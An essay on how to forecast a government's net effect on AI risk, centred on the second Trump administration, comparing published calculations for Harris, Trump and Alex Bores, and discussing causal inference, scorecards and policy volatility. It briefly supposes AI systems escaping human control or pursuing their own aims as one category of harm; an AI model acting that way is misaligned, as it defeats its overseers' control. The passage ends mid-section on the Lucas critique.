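# Forecasting whether a government raises or lowers AI risk overall

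## What it means to forecast a government's effect on AI risk

Governments influence how dangerous artificial intelligence (AI) becomes by writing rules for the companies that build it, deciding which countries may buy the chips that run it, testing new systems, and negotiating with one another on these issues. Forecasting a government's effect on AI risk means estimating how much more or less likely serious harm from AI is with that government in office than with another in its place. People make this judgement loosely when they call a president good or bad for AI safety. The published attempts to make it more carefully concern the second administration of US President Donald Trump, which began in January 2025.

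The record of that administration shows why the judgement is hard. In its first week, Trump signed Executive Order 14179, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025). He had already revoked the previous president's main order on AI safety, and he now told officials to review everything agencies had done under it and to suspend, revise or rescind whatever stood in the way of American dominance in AI.

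In June 2026 the same administration did nearly the opposite when it barred foreign nationals from using two models from the AI company Anthropic, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, because it feared that hostile actors could get around their safeguards. The ban would have covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, so the company took both models offline for everyone. Access returned about two weeks later (Bove, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, 2026). In November 2026 the administration blocked China's remote access to the latest chips (ABC News, *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions needed for Nvidia chip exports*, 2026).

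Someone who worries about AI might score the rollback of rules as raising the risk, and the emergency ban and the chip restriction as lowering it. The combined effect of the three policies is far from obvious, and each score is open to doubt. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, called the June ban "chaotic" and pointed out that a model able to find security flaws helps hospitals and banks patch them, while attackers could use the same ability to break in. The ban took the model offline for two weeks, so neither group could use it. ABC News reports that by May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved the sale of 879,868 older but still powerful chips to companies with Chinese ties, though not all of those approvals led to sales.

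### The basic terms

A policy regime is the set of laws, orders, appointments and habits of decision by which a government handles a subject over its term. The definition includes habits because documents alone would miss a good deal. Nobody could have predicted the June 2026 ban from the January 2025 order, because the ban came from the way the government reacted to events. People also disagree about what the same habits will lead to. An essay in the newsletter Nonzero in February 2026 started from the common view that Trump destabilises most things and would therefore make AI more destabilising too. It then argued that a president with few fixed commitments and a liking for deals might, after a bad enough scare, make an agreement with China on AI safeguards that a more ideological president would refuse.

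AI risk here means the probability of serious harm from AI. A government can therefore raise AI risk even if no harm follows, just as a driver who speeds takes a risk even if they get home safely.

A channel is one route by which a government changes AI risk, such as its rules on developers. The net effect is the difference in AI risk, counting all channels, between having this government and having the alternative. If the risk is 8% with the government and 7% without it, the net effect is an increase of one percentage point. The sign is whether the net effect is an increase or a decrease. Two people can agree about the sign and differ tenfold about the size. They can also agree about the direction of every channel but disagree about the sign because they weigh the channels differently.

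### What the question leaves open

The question "Is this government good or bad for AI risk?" has no definite answer until the person asking it specifies which harm they mean, by what date, compared with which alternative government, and judged on what information.

A forecast of a government's effect on AI risk depends on which harm the forecaster has in mind. FAS's *Artificial Intelligence and Global Risk* (2026), a briefing for policymakers, lists large-scale cyberattacks, the manipulation of public information through synthetic media, and the spread of chemical, biological, nuclear and radiological weapons. Other writers worry most about AI systems escaping human control. Some of them fear the death of everyone, and others a takeover that most people survive. One policy can affect some of these harms much more than others. The June 2026 ban was a response to the fear of people misusing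 a model. Whether it did anything about a model that pursues its own aims is a separate question, and a forecaster who does not specify the harm may conflate the two.

A forecast's end date matters because some effects arrive early and others late. A government that speeds up AI development might raise the risk over the next three years but lower it over fifteen if it also builds institutions that outlast it. A forecast that ends with the presidential term leaves out most of what those institutions do. Metaculus' *2024 Electoral Consequences* (2024), a forecasting tournament on the consequences of electing Trump or Kamala Harris, closes on 31 December 2028, three weeks before the term ends.

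A forecast of a government's effect also needs an alternative to compare it with. Holland (1986) argues in *Statistics and Causal Inference* that the effect of a cause is always relative to another cause, even when the speaker doesn't mention the other one. For the 2024 election, the natural comparison is a Harris administration, but people often compare against something else, such as an imaginary government that kept every policy of January 2025 unchanged. That comparison is unrealistic because a Harris administration would also have had to respond to the models of 2026.

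The invented figures below show how much the estimated effect of a single government on AI risk can vary. Alternative A is a similar government, and alternative B is a more cautious one.

| Harm | By the end of | Compared with | Risk with this government | Risk with the alternative | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic cyberattack | 2028 | A | 5% | 6% | down 1 point |
| Loss of control over AI | 2028 | A | 3% | 2% | up 1 point |
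| Loss of control over AI | 2040 | A | 10% | 12% | down 2 points |
| Loss of control over AI | 2040 | B | 10% | 9% | up 1 point |

Four people who agree on every number could still disagree about whether the government is good or bad for AI risk, if each judges it by a different row.

Of the four, the information available to the forecaster is the easiest to forget. A forecaster in February 2025 had little to go on from the new term except the January order. By March 2026 the White House had a framework for national AI legislation. NYU Stern's *What the Headlines Get Wrong About Trump’s AI Plan* (2026) found that five of the framework's seven pillars called for new federal action, although news coverage treated it as deregulation. In May, Fortune (2026) reported that the administration was considering oversight of advanced models, and that its Center for AI Standards and Innovation had agreed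 with Google, Microsoft and xAI to evaluate some of their models before release. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reported that by early December six companies had committed to hiring outside safety auditors by the end of the month.

A forecast from February 2025 that didn't include any of this may still have been sensible. Each judgement should be given with its date, because whether it was reasonable when made is a separate question from whether it looks right now.

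### The main channels

Most arguments about a government's net effect run through six channels, and each of them can point either way.

- Faster AI progress leaves less time to find and fix dangerous faults, though it can also bring defensive tools sooner or keep the lead with a more careful developer.
- Rivalry with other states can push everyone to cut corners, while measures that hold a rival back may give the leader room to slow down.
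- Rules on developers can force them to test and disclose, or can tie them up in paperwork that has little to do with the worst harms.
- A competent state can contain an emergency quickly, and it can also carry out a bad plan more thoroughly than a clumsy state could.
- If only a few people control the most capable systems, those systems are easier to guard, but those few have more power to abuse.
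- International cooperation can produce safeguards that no country could secure alone, or an agreement that reassures everybody while one side ignores it.

It takes evidence to determine how large each of these effects is and whether it raises or lowers risk in practice. People who share all the definitions above still disagree about both.

### Seeing, doing and imagining

"The risk if this government is in office" can mean three different things, and the computer scientist Judea Pearl has a notation that distinguishes them. *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (Pearl, 2018) ranks questions on three levels: what we can infer about one thing from observing another, what would happen if we acted, and what would have happened had we acted differently. Information from a lower level is never enough to answer a question on a higher one.

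*ML beyond Curve Fitting*, an introduction to causal inference, uses an espresso machine to illustrate the difference between observing something and bringing it about. The machine has a gauge that shows the pressure in its boiler. If the gauge reads 1 bar (B), the pressure is probably close to 1 bar (A). The probability of A given B is a conditional probability, written P(A|B). If somebody instead pushes the needle to 1 bar by hand, the pressure in the boiler doesn't change. The probability of A when someone brings B about is written P(A|do(B)), and here it is quite different from P(A|B).

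The third level covers counterfactual questions, which are about what would have happened if something had been different. Suppose the machine had been on for only five minutes this morning and the coffee came out weak. Would it have been better after twenty minutes? Trying again tomorrow would help a little, but the beans and water may differ from this morning's. To answer the question for this morning, one has to take what happened, change only the warm-up time, and work out the rest from how the machine makes coffee.

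A tournament such as the one on Metaculus asks for conditional forecasts of the P(A|B) kind: how likely an event is, given that a certain candidate wins. The net effect is a causal matter, and it takes the second form. If H is the harm, T the date, G the government and G′ the alternative, then

net effect = P(H by T | do(G)) − P(H by T | do(G′)).

The two kinds of probability may differ for governments, as they do for the gauge, because of confounding. Something that influences both the election result and AI risk could make one look like the cause of the other.

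The question also changes over time. A voter in October 2024 who asked what would follow from electing Trump was asking about an action not yet taken. Someone who asks in December 2026 whether the risk is higher than it would have been under Harris is asking about a counterfactual, and must decide which later events to include in it. It should include technical advances that would have come under any president, but perhaps not the White House agreement on auditors, though a Harris administration might have reached something similar in a different way.

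### Why only one world is visible

In ordinary forecasting, the outcome eventually becomes known. If someone gives a 60% chance that the Commerce Department will approve another half a million chips for Chinese firms by a certain date, everyone can check on that date whether it did. After a few hundred such questions, we can tell good forecasters from bad ones.

A government's net effect on AI risk can't be observed directly, because it is the difference between the world with the government's actions and the world without them, and only one of those worlds happens. Holland called this the fundamental problem of causal inference. For example, a pupil who spends the year on a new arithmetic course cannot also spend it on the old one, so nobody can observe the new course's effect on that pupil. *Bounding Causal Effects and Counterfactuals* (2025) ranks counterfactuals as the hardest causal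 questions because answering them requires modelling the observed and hypothetical worlds together and reconciling the two.

Holland describes two ways scientists get around the problem. In a laboratory, they may assume that a piece of equipment behaves the same today as it did yesterday, and compare the two days. With many subjects, they can give the new course to some pupils and the old one to others, and compare the averages. This helps them estimate the course's average effect, though it can't establish the effect on any one child. Neither method helps much with a presidency. AI systems changed so much between 2022 and 2026 that comparing the United States in those two years wouldn't isolate the effect of a different president. There is also no large group of similar countries, each with leading AI companies, to which governments could be randomly assigned.

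Small differences in risk are also hard to detect from outcomes. Suppose someone could watch both worlds, and the true chances of catastrophe were 8% and 7%. If the outcomes were independent, the observer would see no catastrophe in either world about 86% of the time, and would have learned almost nothing about which government was safer. With only one world to watch, the absence of a catastrophe favours a forecast of 7% over one of 8% by a ratio of about 1.01 to 1. Even with a perfect record of events, forecasters would have to rely mostly on arguments about causes.

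Writers disagree about how to forecast the overall effect when some factors raise the risk and others lower it. Some hold that a forecaster can add these factors up by estimating the risk under each government and taking the difference. Others think that an erratic government mainly widens the range of possible outcomes, both good and bad, so forecasters should be more uncertain and not give a single answer. A more practical group would set the overall question aside and have forecasters answer smaller conditional questions, about particular laws, agreements or accidents, that events can settle. The most sceptical writers think nobody can know even whether a government raises or lowers the risk, because consequences too remote or too complicated to trace may outweigh all those anyone can estimate.

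## The view that opposing factors can be added up

A voter who cares about AI can choose only one presidential candidate, so they have to weigh one candidate's caution against the other's ability to get things done. A donor deciding where to send money has to do the same. Since this weighing will happen anyway, people who favour a single net figure would rather do it on paper, where others can see it and object.

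A number is also more informative than a verdict of better or worse. Cutting the risk by two percentage points and cutting it by a hundredth of a point are both improvements, but a donor who could fund safety research instead needs to know which of them the money would achieve. Numbers are easier to criticize, too. If somebody says a candidate would raise the chance of catastrophe from 30% to 35%, a critic can ask where the five points came from, whereas it is hard to know what to dispute in the claim that the candidate is "worse for AI".

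Two candidates can be compared even if neither is good. *AI Risk and the US Presidential Candidates*, an essay written when Joe Biden was still the expected Democratic nominee, asked only who was most likely to end up promoting a somewhat helpful AI policy. It said that no candidate had both noticed the problem and proposed an ideal solution.

### The scorecard for Harris

In September 2024, a group of volunteers, many of them from AI safety circles, published a post on the forum LessWrong arguing for Harris on the basis of AI risk. They thought that powerful AI might well arrive during the next presidency, and that a candidate's response to new evidence would then matter more than their current AI platform. So they compared Harris and Trump mainly on traits they would want in a leader in that situation.

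| Trait | The volunteers' verdict |
|---|---|
| Appreciates the risks from AI | Unclear |
| Listens to advisers who worry about AI | Moderate Harris win |
| General competence | Moderate Harris win |
| Caution about risks in general | Moderate Harris win |
| Willing to act outside the political mainstream | Moderate Trump win |
| Can tell good arguments from bad | Strong Harris win |
| Respects democratic norms | Strong Harris win |
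| Not overly motivated by power | Strong Harris win |
| Carries out projects without red tape | Moderate Trump win |
| Forward-looking and adaptable | Weak Harris win |
| Avoids hobbling companies unnecessarily | Weak Trump win |
| Able and keen to negotiate internationally | Weak Harris win |

The first row is marked "unclear" because the evidence about both Harris and Trump was mixed. Harris had helped secure safety commitments from leading AI companies in 2023 and had warned that AI might endanger humanity's existence, but she usually emphasized present harms more. Trump had voiced some worries about AI but had promised to repeal Biden's order on AI safety. Among his backers, Elon Musk had supported SB 1047, a Californian AI safety bill, but the investor Marc Andreessen opposed regulation.

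Trump's two moderate wins were largely due to Operation Warp Speed, his first administration's programme to speed up Covid vaccines. The volunteers marked him down for trying to overturn the 2020 election and for what several of his former advisers had said about his reasoning.

They never added up the rows, and they said the relative importance of the traits was unclear. But they called Trump's drive for power, his lack of respect for democratic institutions and his lack of competence "essentially disqualifying all on their own". This judgment works as a veto, because nothing in the other rows could have outweighed those traits.

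### The Harris calculation

To estimate the risk under each candidate, the volunteers then took the chance that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people in all areas, would arrive before 2032. They multiplied it by the chance that, if AGI arrived, an existential catastrophe such as human extinction would follow before 2032.

- Under Harris: 25% × 30% = 7.5%
- Under Trump: 25% × 35% = 8.75%

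Electing Harris would therefore have lowered the risk by a net 1.25 percentage points, or about a seventh of the risk under Trump. The volunteers described the inputs as "extremely rough and made up" but thought the exercise useful.

The volunteers then doubled the figure, because they assumed that a president's effects on AI risk after 2032, nuclear war, pandemics and the chance of lasting totalitarianism together mattered as much as AGI before 2032. They called this assumption conservative but gave no estimate for any of the parts. Finally, they multiplied the doubled figure by the effect of campaign money. They estimated that $10 million, well spent, would raise Harris's chance of winning by 0.16 percentage points, which implies a reduction in existential risk of about 0.004 percentage points.

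They also cited a March 2024 survey in which 26 experts on AI safety and governance compared Trump with Biden. On average, the experts expected the future to be worth 25% more if Biden won. The median answer was only 9%, so a few very large answers must have pulled up the average.

The multiplication is easy to follow, but it doesn't show the opposing factors separately. Their combined effect is the five-point gap between 30% and 35%, and the volunteers didn't explain how they got from the scorecard to that gap. One reader asked how much of it came from the AI policies each candidate would pursue and how much from competence and respect for democracy. To answer, the volunteers would have needed to estimate each factor's contribution, perhaps adding three points for weaker safety rules and three for the abuse of power, then subtracting one for Trump's ability to act quickly. Without those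 estimates, a critic who thinks they overrated one factor can't tell how far to adjust the total.

### The published case for Trump

Hammond (2024), in *The EA Case for Trump 2024*, weighed the same election and reached the opposite conclusion. "EA" stands for effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, often with explicit calculations. Sam Hammond, an economist who doesn't quite consider himself a member, asked which candidate a person casting the deciding vote should choose by the movement's own standards.

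His rules for the comparison differ from those of the LessWrong volunteers. He considers only what the election could still change, so he leaves out the end of the constitutional right to abortion, which had already happened and which Harris couldn't simply reverse. He also thinks personal character, which takes up much of the volunteers' scorecard, should count only through its effects on outcomes, if at all.

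Most of the essay is about innovation. Hammond cites an estimate that price controls introduced under Biden would lead to 135 fewer new drugs by 2039, and expects Trump to try to undo the controls. He credits Operation Warp Speed with directly saving about 140,000 American lives. But he says the next president's response to AGI could easily overshadow everything else he discusses, so by his reasoning the overall verdict depends heavily on the part about AI.

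Hammond begins that part of his argument with the political scientists Matt Grossmann and David Hopkins, who describe the Democratic Party as a coalition of social groups and the Republican Party as the vehicle of an ideological movement. The dangers of AGI are still mostly theoretical, so no large group of voters or workers is demanding protection from them. Hammond infers that a party acting on general principles will find it easier to respond than one acting at the request of its member groups. He expects Democratic groups to shift attention to bias and discrimination, and to resist the reforms that a world with AGI would need.

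He cites Operation Warp Speed as a precedent. In 2019, economists on Trump's staff published a report on the value of making vaccines faster. No lobby had asked for it, but it led to an executive order that created the framework for the programme.

Hammond served on the AI policy committee of Project 2025, a conservative plan for a second Trump term, and reports that its members took AGI and its risks seriously. He adds that libertarians fear AI surveillance and that many populists and evangelicals have their own reasons for alarm. Finally, he argues that the United States, not China, should be the first country to build AGI if being first brings even a modest chance of a decisive advantage over rivals.

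A party that can act on principle without waiting for a lobby can also deregulate on principle, which weakens the argument from party structure. Hammond himself describes the typical Republican lawmaker as much more of a technological optimist than a pessimist. An online critic of the essay rejected his rule about character, arguing that a president's decisions roughly follow the party's in ordinary times but depend a great deal on the person in a crisis, and that crises become more important as AGI approaches. The same critic thought that the argument about China encourages the race that makes AI dangerous.

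Dean Ball's *AI Safety Under Republican Leadership* (2024) made a narrower case shortly after the election. Ball expected the new administration to be sceptical of regulation in general, and asked only how it might handle research into major AI risks. He complained that Biden's policy treated every problem as part of every other problem. He quoted the AI Risk Management Framework, voluntary guidelines from a federal standards agency, which recommends that companies consult environmental groups, advocacy groups and many others about social trade-offs before they release or use an AI system. Several state laws and bills then referred to the framework, some as a minimum standard.

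In Ball's view, this approach made focused technical work unlikely to succeed and led many Republicans to see AI safety as a progressive cause, to the point that some wanted to close the government's AI Safety Institute. Republicans who became convinced that the major risks deserved study could hire good technical people, let them work without interference, and cooperate closely with the leading companies.

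Ball and the volunteers even read Harris's 2023 remarks on AI differently. She had said that harms such as deepfakes can feel existential to their victims. The volunteers noted this but gave her some credit for also mentioning threats to humanity's survival. Ball saw the comparison as another sign that the government couldn't distinguish catastrophic risks from other risks.

Ball said he was describing an opportunity, not making a prediction, so we can't simply enter his essay into a calculation as a forecast. But we can use the volunteers' figures to work out how likely the opportunity would need to be to reverse their result. Suppose a focused Republican programme would cut the chance of catastrophe, given AGI, from 35% to 25%. A 50% chance of such a programme would bring the expected figure under Trump down to 30%, level with Harris, so the result would reverse only if the programme were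 more likely than not.

### Testing the calculation

The volunteers put the chance of AGI before 2032 at 25% whoever won, so their estimate leaves out one of the main ways a government can affect AI risk, which is by changing the speed of AI progress. The table keeps their 7.5% for Harris and changes the inputs for Trump.

| Chance of AGI before 2032 under Trump | Chance of catastrophe given AGI | Overall risk under Trump | Compared with Harris |
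|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 35% | 8.75% | up 1.25 points |
| 30% | 35% | 10.5% | up 3 points |
| 21.4% | 35% | 7.5% | no difference |
| 20% | 35% | 7% | down 0.5 points |
| 25% | 28% | 7% | down 0.5 points |

If a Trump presidency lowered the chance of AGI before 2032 from 25% to below about 21.4%, overall risk would be lower under Trump than under Harris, even though AGI would still be more dangerous under Trump if it came. Whatever the starting chance of AGI, the two overall risks are equal when the chance under Trump is six-sevenths of the chance under Harris, because the risk if AGI arrives is 30% under Harris and 35% under Trump. Someone who thinks AGI before 2032 is 80% likely would get a gap of four percentage points instead of 1.25, and Trump would have to lower that 80% to about 69% to close the gap.

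A change of that size is plausible. The volunteers worried that Trump's foreign policy would make a Chinese invasion of Taiwan more likely, and they counted this against him. One reader pointed out that an invasion would destroy the main source of advanced chips and so slow AI down. Though terrible for other reasons, this could count in Trump's favour in a calculation about AGI before 2032. But Hammond describes a draft order from a group close to Trump that called for abundant energy and "Manhattan Projects" for defence, which is a reason to expect faster AI progress under Trump. If such plans raised the chance of AGI to 30%, the gap between the candidates would more than double.

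The forecast's end date can exaggerate the benefit of a delay. If a delay moved AGI from 2031 to 2033, after the forecast ends, the calculation would include no risk from it, even though the catastrophe might only have been postponed. A delay lowers the risk in the longer run if people use the extra time to make AI safer, or if a more careful government is in charge when AGI arrives.

The other inputs are just as uncertain. Guesses of 20% for one candidate and 50% for the other would have given one reader of the LessWrong post an overwhelming case for Harris, but the reader said the reverse seemed just as possible. A five-point gap means little when either number could be off by 20 points.

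A defender of this view can reasonably reply that the gap between the two risk estimates could be more reliable than either estimate. Most of the uncertainty is about how dangerous AGI is, which is the same under either president, so someone who learned that AI is very hard to control would raise both estimates. The gap can also be quite uncertain and still be useful. If the best guess is that risk is five points lower under Harris, and the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 15 points, there is still a 63% chance that Harris is the safer choice. That forecast is weak, but a voter who cared only about AI risk would have no reason to ignore it.

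### Problems with weighing and adding

A total will be wrong if it counts the same fact twice. The volunteers cited Operation Warp Speed as evidence of both Trump's willingness to do unusual things and his ability to carry out projects. They counted his decision to kill the Iranian general Qasem Soleimani against him, as evidence that he lacked caution, and also for him, as evidence that he would act outside the mainstream. General competence and the ability to judge arguments also overlap, as do respect for democracy and a limited appetite for power.

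Double counting inflates both totals but doesn't change the winner. If a weak win is worth one point, a moderate win two and a strong win three, Harris leads by 17 to 5. If each overlapping pair counts only once, at the higher of its two scores, the result is 12 to 3. Defenders of scorecards can fairly say that double counting is a fault in one list, and that anybody can fix it because the list is public.

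A harder problem is that some factors change the value of others. Suppose that a president facing an AI emergency picks a good plan with probability *q* and carries out the chosen plan, good or bad, with probability *e*. If a good plan helps as much as a bad plan harms, the expected benefit is proportional to *e* × (2*q* − 1). For a president who picks well 70% of the time, doubling *e* from 0.4 to 0.8 raises the benefit from 0.16 to 0.32. For one who picks well only 40% of the time, the same doubling lowers it from −0.08 to −0.16.

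The volunteers gave Trump credit for execution and Harris credit for judgement, as if the two were separate. If they were right that Trump's judgement was poor, his skill at carrying out projects might count against him. Someone who trusts his judgement more than they did should treat that skill as a larger advantage.

Addition can't capture this, but a defender of the view can use other methods. The Harris calculation already multiplies two quantities, and a forecaster could extend it into a tree of scenarios, with separate branches for a good plan done well, a bad plan done well and so on. But every branch needs its own probability, and hardly any of these probabilities have data behind them. A detailed tree can look more scientific than the simple calculation but contain more guesswork.

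The choice of weights leaves the most room for bias. On the 17-to-5 scoring, the candidates would tie if Trump's three winning traits each mattered 3.4 times as much as the others. The volunteers admitted that the next president might need to take highly unusual and risky actions quickly, and that Trump could suit such a situation better. A person who expects such an emergency could defend weights that favour him, even ones that may sound extreme.

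In practice, people often know which candidate they prefer before they decide what matters. Some of the volunteers had dropped other work to help defeat Trump, and Hammond had worked on plans for a Trump administration. This doesn't make their arguments wrong, but it makes it harder to believe that they chose the weights before the candidate. People can also give the same trait very different weights. The volunteers considered Trump's attempt to overturn the 2020 election nearly disqualifying. *Three months in, evaluating three rationalist cases for Trump*, a later review, quotes a writer who thought Trump should be in jail for attempting a coup but still preferred him as the more pro-market candidate.

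Supporters of scorecards reply that people who judge without one also give factors different weights, but keep those weights hidden. The volunteers invited readers to copy their spreadsheet and enter their own numbers, which an ordinary endorsement doesn't allow. It would be better still to publish the weights before scoring anyone and then test the scorecard on past presidents to see whether its results are sensible, but neither side did this in 2024.

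### A narrower use: the Bores estimate

Some of these problems shrink when the question is smaller. In October 2025, Neyman (2025), in *Consider donating to Alex Bores, author of the RAISE Act*, estimated how much it would reduce existential risk to elect one person to the US House of Representatives. Alex Bores, a member of the New York legislature, had sponsored a state bill that would require large AI developers to follow safety plans and report dangerous incidents. Eric Neyman reached his estimate by multiplying four numbers:

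- 5 percentage points, the difference in existential risk between a US government that generally makes wise decisions about AI and one that generally makes unwise ones
- 10%, the share of the government's influence that belongs to Congress
- 2%, the improvement in Congress's handling of AI if Bores were a member
- 2, a multiplier for what he might achieve in other roles, such as a cabinet post

The product is 0.02 percentage points, or 1 in 5,000. Neyman wrote out the steps so that readers could put in their own numbers, and this lets critics see which steps to dispute. His estimate of 5 points for the entire difference between wise and unwise government also offers a rough check on the Harris calculation. The volunteers assigned the equivalent of a quarter of that difference to the choice between two candidates, counting only the years before 2032. Someone who accepts both estimates must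 think that Harris and Trump differed greatly on AI.

Explicit figures also let a donor compare the two campaigns, which two endorsements would not. Neyman estimated that $85,000 given on the day Bores launched his campaign would raise his chance of winning by one percentage point. At that rate, reducing risk by a hundredth of a point cost about $4 million. The volunteers' estimates for Harris, without the doubling for other risks, imply about $50 million for the same reduction. The comparison is no better than the guesses behind it.

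Even in this case, it is debatable whether the effect is positive or negative. A commenter noticed that Bores had described AI safety as good for innovation, and worried that he might resist a ban on the most advanced AI more firmly than an average Democrat would. Bores looks better than the alternative if modest regulation is the most that can be achieved, but if a ban becomes possible and safety requires it, Neyman's 2% could have the wrong sign.

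*Epistemic spot check* independently tested part of the estimate by rebuilding Neyman's model of the election and replacing most of his single numbers with ranges. For donations made later in 2025, Neyman's figures implied that one extra percentage point of winning chance would probably cost between $49,000 and $210,000. The new model widened this to between $36,000 and $380,000, mainly because nobody knows how much a campaign must spend to gain a vote. Past turnout and research on campaign spending were available to inform this part of the estimate. How much winning the seat would lower the risk was much harder to estimate, and the check deferred that question.

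Neyman's own corrections followed the same pattern. In *Update on the Alex Bores campaign* (2026), published two months before the primary, he raised his estimate of Bores's chance of winning from 20% to 30%. He also estimated that a $3,500 donation would now add a little over 0.01 percentage points to that chance, down from about 0.04 on launch day. Early money had helped Bores attract support, and outside groups were spending more than Neyman had expected, so each extra dollar had less effect. He wrote that the benefits of a Bores victory now looked greater, partly because it would make politicians less afraid of an industry-funded group that was attacking Bores, but he did not put a new number on them.

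The group's spending against Bores had grown to more than $7 million, while groups partly funded by Anthropic had spent more than $10 million to help him (Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi, *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud*, 2026). Micah Lasher, whom Neyman had considered the favourite from the start, won the primary on 23 June (CBS News, *Assemblyman Micah Lasher wins crowded Democratic House primary in NY-12*, 2026). A candidate with a 30% chance usually loses, so Bores's loss is only weak evidence about whether 30% was right. The loss also can't test the 1 in 5,000 figure, which was an estimate of what would follow if Bores won.

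## The view that there is no single answer, only more uncertainty

Malcolm Murray, who writes about AI risk, did not think an analysis of the 2024 election could end in one verdict. The LessWrong volunteers and Hammond all thought it could, though they disagreed about the election. In a November 2024 essay, Murray considered four forces acting on the incoming Trump administration and judged each band of AI risk separately. Murray concluded that bias in AI systems would get worse, that the risks from advanced AI might fall, and that the effects on everything in between were mixed. The only change Murray considered certain was an increase in uncertainty.

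Three days after the vote, Goldman (2024), in *Think Donald Trump’s AI policy plans are predictable?*, also told readers to prepare for surprises. Brookings' *AI policy directions in the new Trump administration* (2024) predicted unexpected developments in AI itself during the next four years.

Murray claims that a forecaster shouldn't merge the effects on different harms into a single figure, and that the new government would make the level of risk harder to predict. Either claim could be true without the other, since effects that nobody can sensibly merge might still be easy to foresee.

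### Choosing without a net figure

Supporters of a net figure point out that a voter still has to choose a candidate, and an answer like "bias worse, advanced AI possibly better" doesn't settle which one. Dean Ball did give a single verdict, calling Trump and the Republicans "far better positioned", but he was judging only research into major AI risks, which is one part of Murray's list.

Murray's defenders can reply that a list shows which values decide the choice. Suppose a government increases the harm from biased AI by 4 units, leaves the middle band unchanged and reduces the harm from advanced AI by 1 unit. A voter who counts all units equally should oppose this government, but one who thinks a unit of harm from advanced AI matters more than four times as much as a unit of harm from biased AI should support it. The two voters agree about what the government will do and differ only in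 their values, which a single net figure would hide.

The word "possibly" makes the ranking much more fragile. If there is a 55% chance that the harm from advanced AI falls by one unit and a 45% chance that it rises by one, the expected improvement is only 0.1 units. Harm from advanced AI must now matter more than 40 times as much as harm from bias before the voter should support the government. Many people who worry about human extinction would readily accept a weight of 40. But their vote would depend on a probability close to 50%, and if the 55% were really 49%, no weight would be large enough to justify supporting the government.

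So a voter can't avoid a ranking, though it may be a weak one. But a company deciding how to test its models, or a foundation planning grants for the next four years, has no say in who governs and mainly needs to know what to prepare for. If Murray's claim about uncertainty is true, it is more useful to them than a verdict would be.

### Few people decide, and successors can undo it

Some governments change policy more often and more sharply than others. *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis* (Tsebelis, 2000) explains much of the difference by counting veto players, the people or bodies whose agreement a change requires. A new American law normally needs the agreement of three veto players: the House, the Senate and the president. Policy becomes more stable as the number of veto players grows and as their views move further apart.

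Suppose, for example, that AI rules run from 0 (none) to 10 (very strict) and now stand at 4. Each player accepts any change that brings the rules closer to its own ideal. The president's ideal is 2 and the Senate's is 3, so they might agree on a law at 3. The next president's ideal is 9, but the rules already match the Senate's ideal, so it rejects any change and they stay at 3. If presidents could set the rules alone, the rules would go from 4 to 2 and then to 9.

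The evidence from other fields mostly fits this theory. Henisz (2004), in *Political Institutions and Policy Volatility*, found that checks and balances make government spending and revenue less volatile. His measure of those checks estimates how far a change in one actor's preferences could change policy (Henisz, *POLCON_2005 Codebook*, 2015). *Veto Players and Law Production in Parliamentary Democracies* (1999) examined laws on working time and conditions in 15 West European countries from 1981 to 1991. Governments produced fewer significant laws when they had more parties or their parties were further apart, and more when they differed more from their predecessors.

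American AI policy has had few such checks because little of it is in statute. Stimson Center's *The Uncertain Future of AI Regulation in a Second Trump Term* (2025) noted that the United States had no comprehensive federal AI law and governed AI largely through executive orders. A president can issue these alone, and *To Revoke or Not Revoke?* (Thrower, 2017) points out that later administrations can easily change them.

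Some executive orders are reversed every time the presidency changes party. In April 1992, George H. W. Bush required federal contractors to tell employees that they didn't have to join a union. Bill Clinton reversed the order in February 1993, George W. Bush reversed Clinton's in February 2001, and Barack Obama reversed Bush's in January 2009, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Executive Orders and Presidential Transitions*.

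The scale of such reversals has grown. In his first 100 days, Joe Biden revoked a record 42 of Trump's orders. Trump then revoked 91 of Biden's in January and February 2025, 67 of them with a single order, according to Lawfare's *Understanding Executive Orders 14148 and 14236*. Trump has also issued far more orders for a successor to reverse. States United, in *Executive (Dis)Order* (2026), counted 143 in his first 100 days, against an average of 19.8 for presidents from Kennedy to Biden. States United is an advocacy group that supports states opposing the orders, but anyone can check its count.

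Revoking an order doesn't always undo its effects. A new president can stop further sales of chips to China but can't recall the chips already there. Most executive orders also survive changes of president, often because they deal with uncontroversial matters. The AI safety order that Trump revoked in January 2025 dealt with an issue that parties fight over, so it was more likely to be revoked than a typical order.

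When one person can make policy, forecasters have to predict what that person and their advisers will do. The February 2026 essay in Nonzero describes Trump as caring more about his approval rating than about any of his ideological instincts. As an example, it says his support for an immigration crackdown in Minneapolis weakened once the crackdown proved unpopular. If this is right, Trump may be more predictable than he looks, because forecasters can watch the polls. But they would then have to forecast what the public will think about AI after events that haven't happened yet, which may not be any easier.

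Advisers make forecasting harder because they disagree and their influence changes. In March 2025 the Stimson Center expected Trump's AI policy to end up resembling Biden's, partly because Elon Musk, who in 2023 had endorsed a pause on training powerful models, might have more influence than David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI. By 2026 the important groups were different. Leicht's *Locked Down* describes control over AI policy moving from technology entrepreneurs to intelligence agencies. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* reported that officials who once sneered at AI safety had reconsidered because of a new model.

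New models would have surprised a Harris administration as well, so rapid progress in AI doesn't by itself make one government less predictable than another. It adds more uncertainty where policy can change quickly. A president acting alone can respond to each new model, perhaps in opposite ways, while a government that needed Congress to approve each response would often still be debating the last model when the next one arrived.

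Democrats "have swept the midterms" of November 2026, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *After the Blue Wave, What Do Voters Want From the Economy?* (2026). This should make new laws harder to pass, because the people who must agree on them will be further apart. It will do much less to keep executive orders from changing, and if Congress is deadlocked, the president may even have more reason to use them.

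### When past patterns stop holding

Forecasters usually learn from the past, and a change of government can make the past a worse guide. In the classic account of this problem, *Econometric Policy Evaluation*, the economist Robert Lucas criticized economic models that contained a Phillips curve, the pattern in which unemployment tends to be lower when inflation is higher. Simulations with these models implied that a government could have permanently lower unemployment if it accepted permanently higher inflation. Lucas argued that the pattern wouldn't hold if a government tried this.

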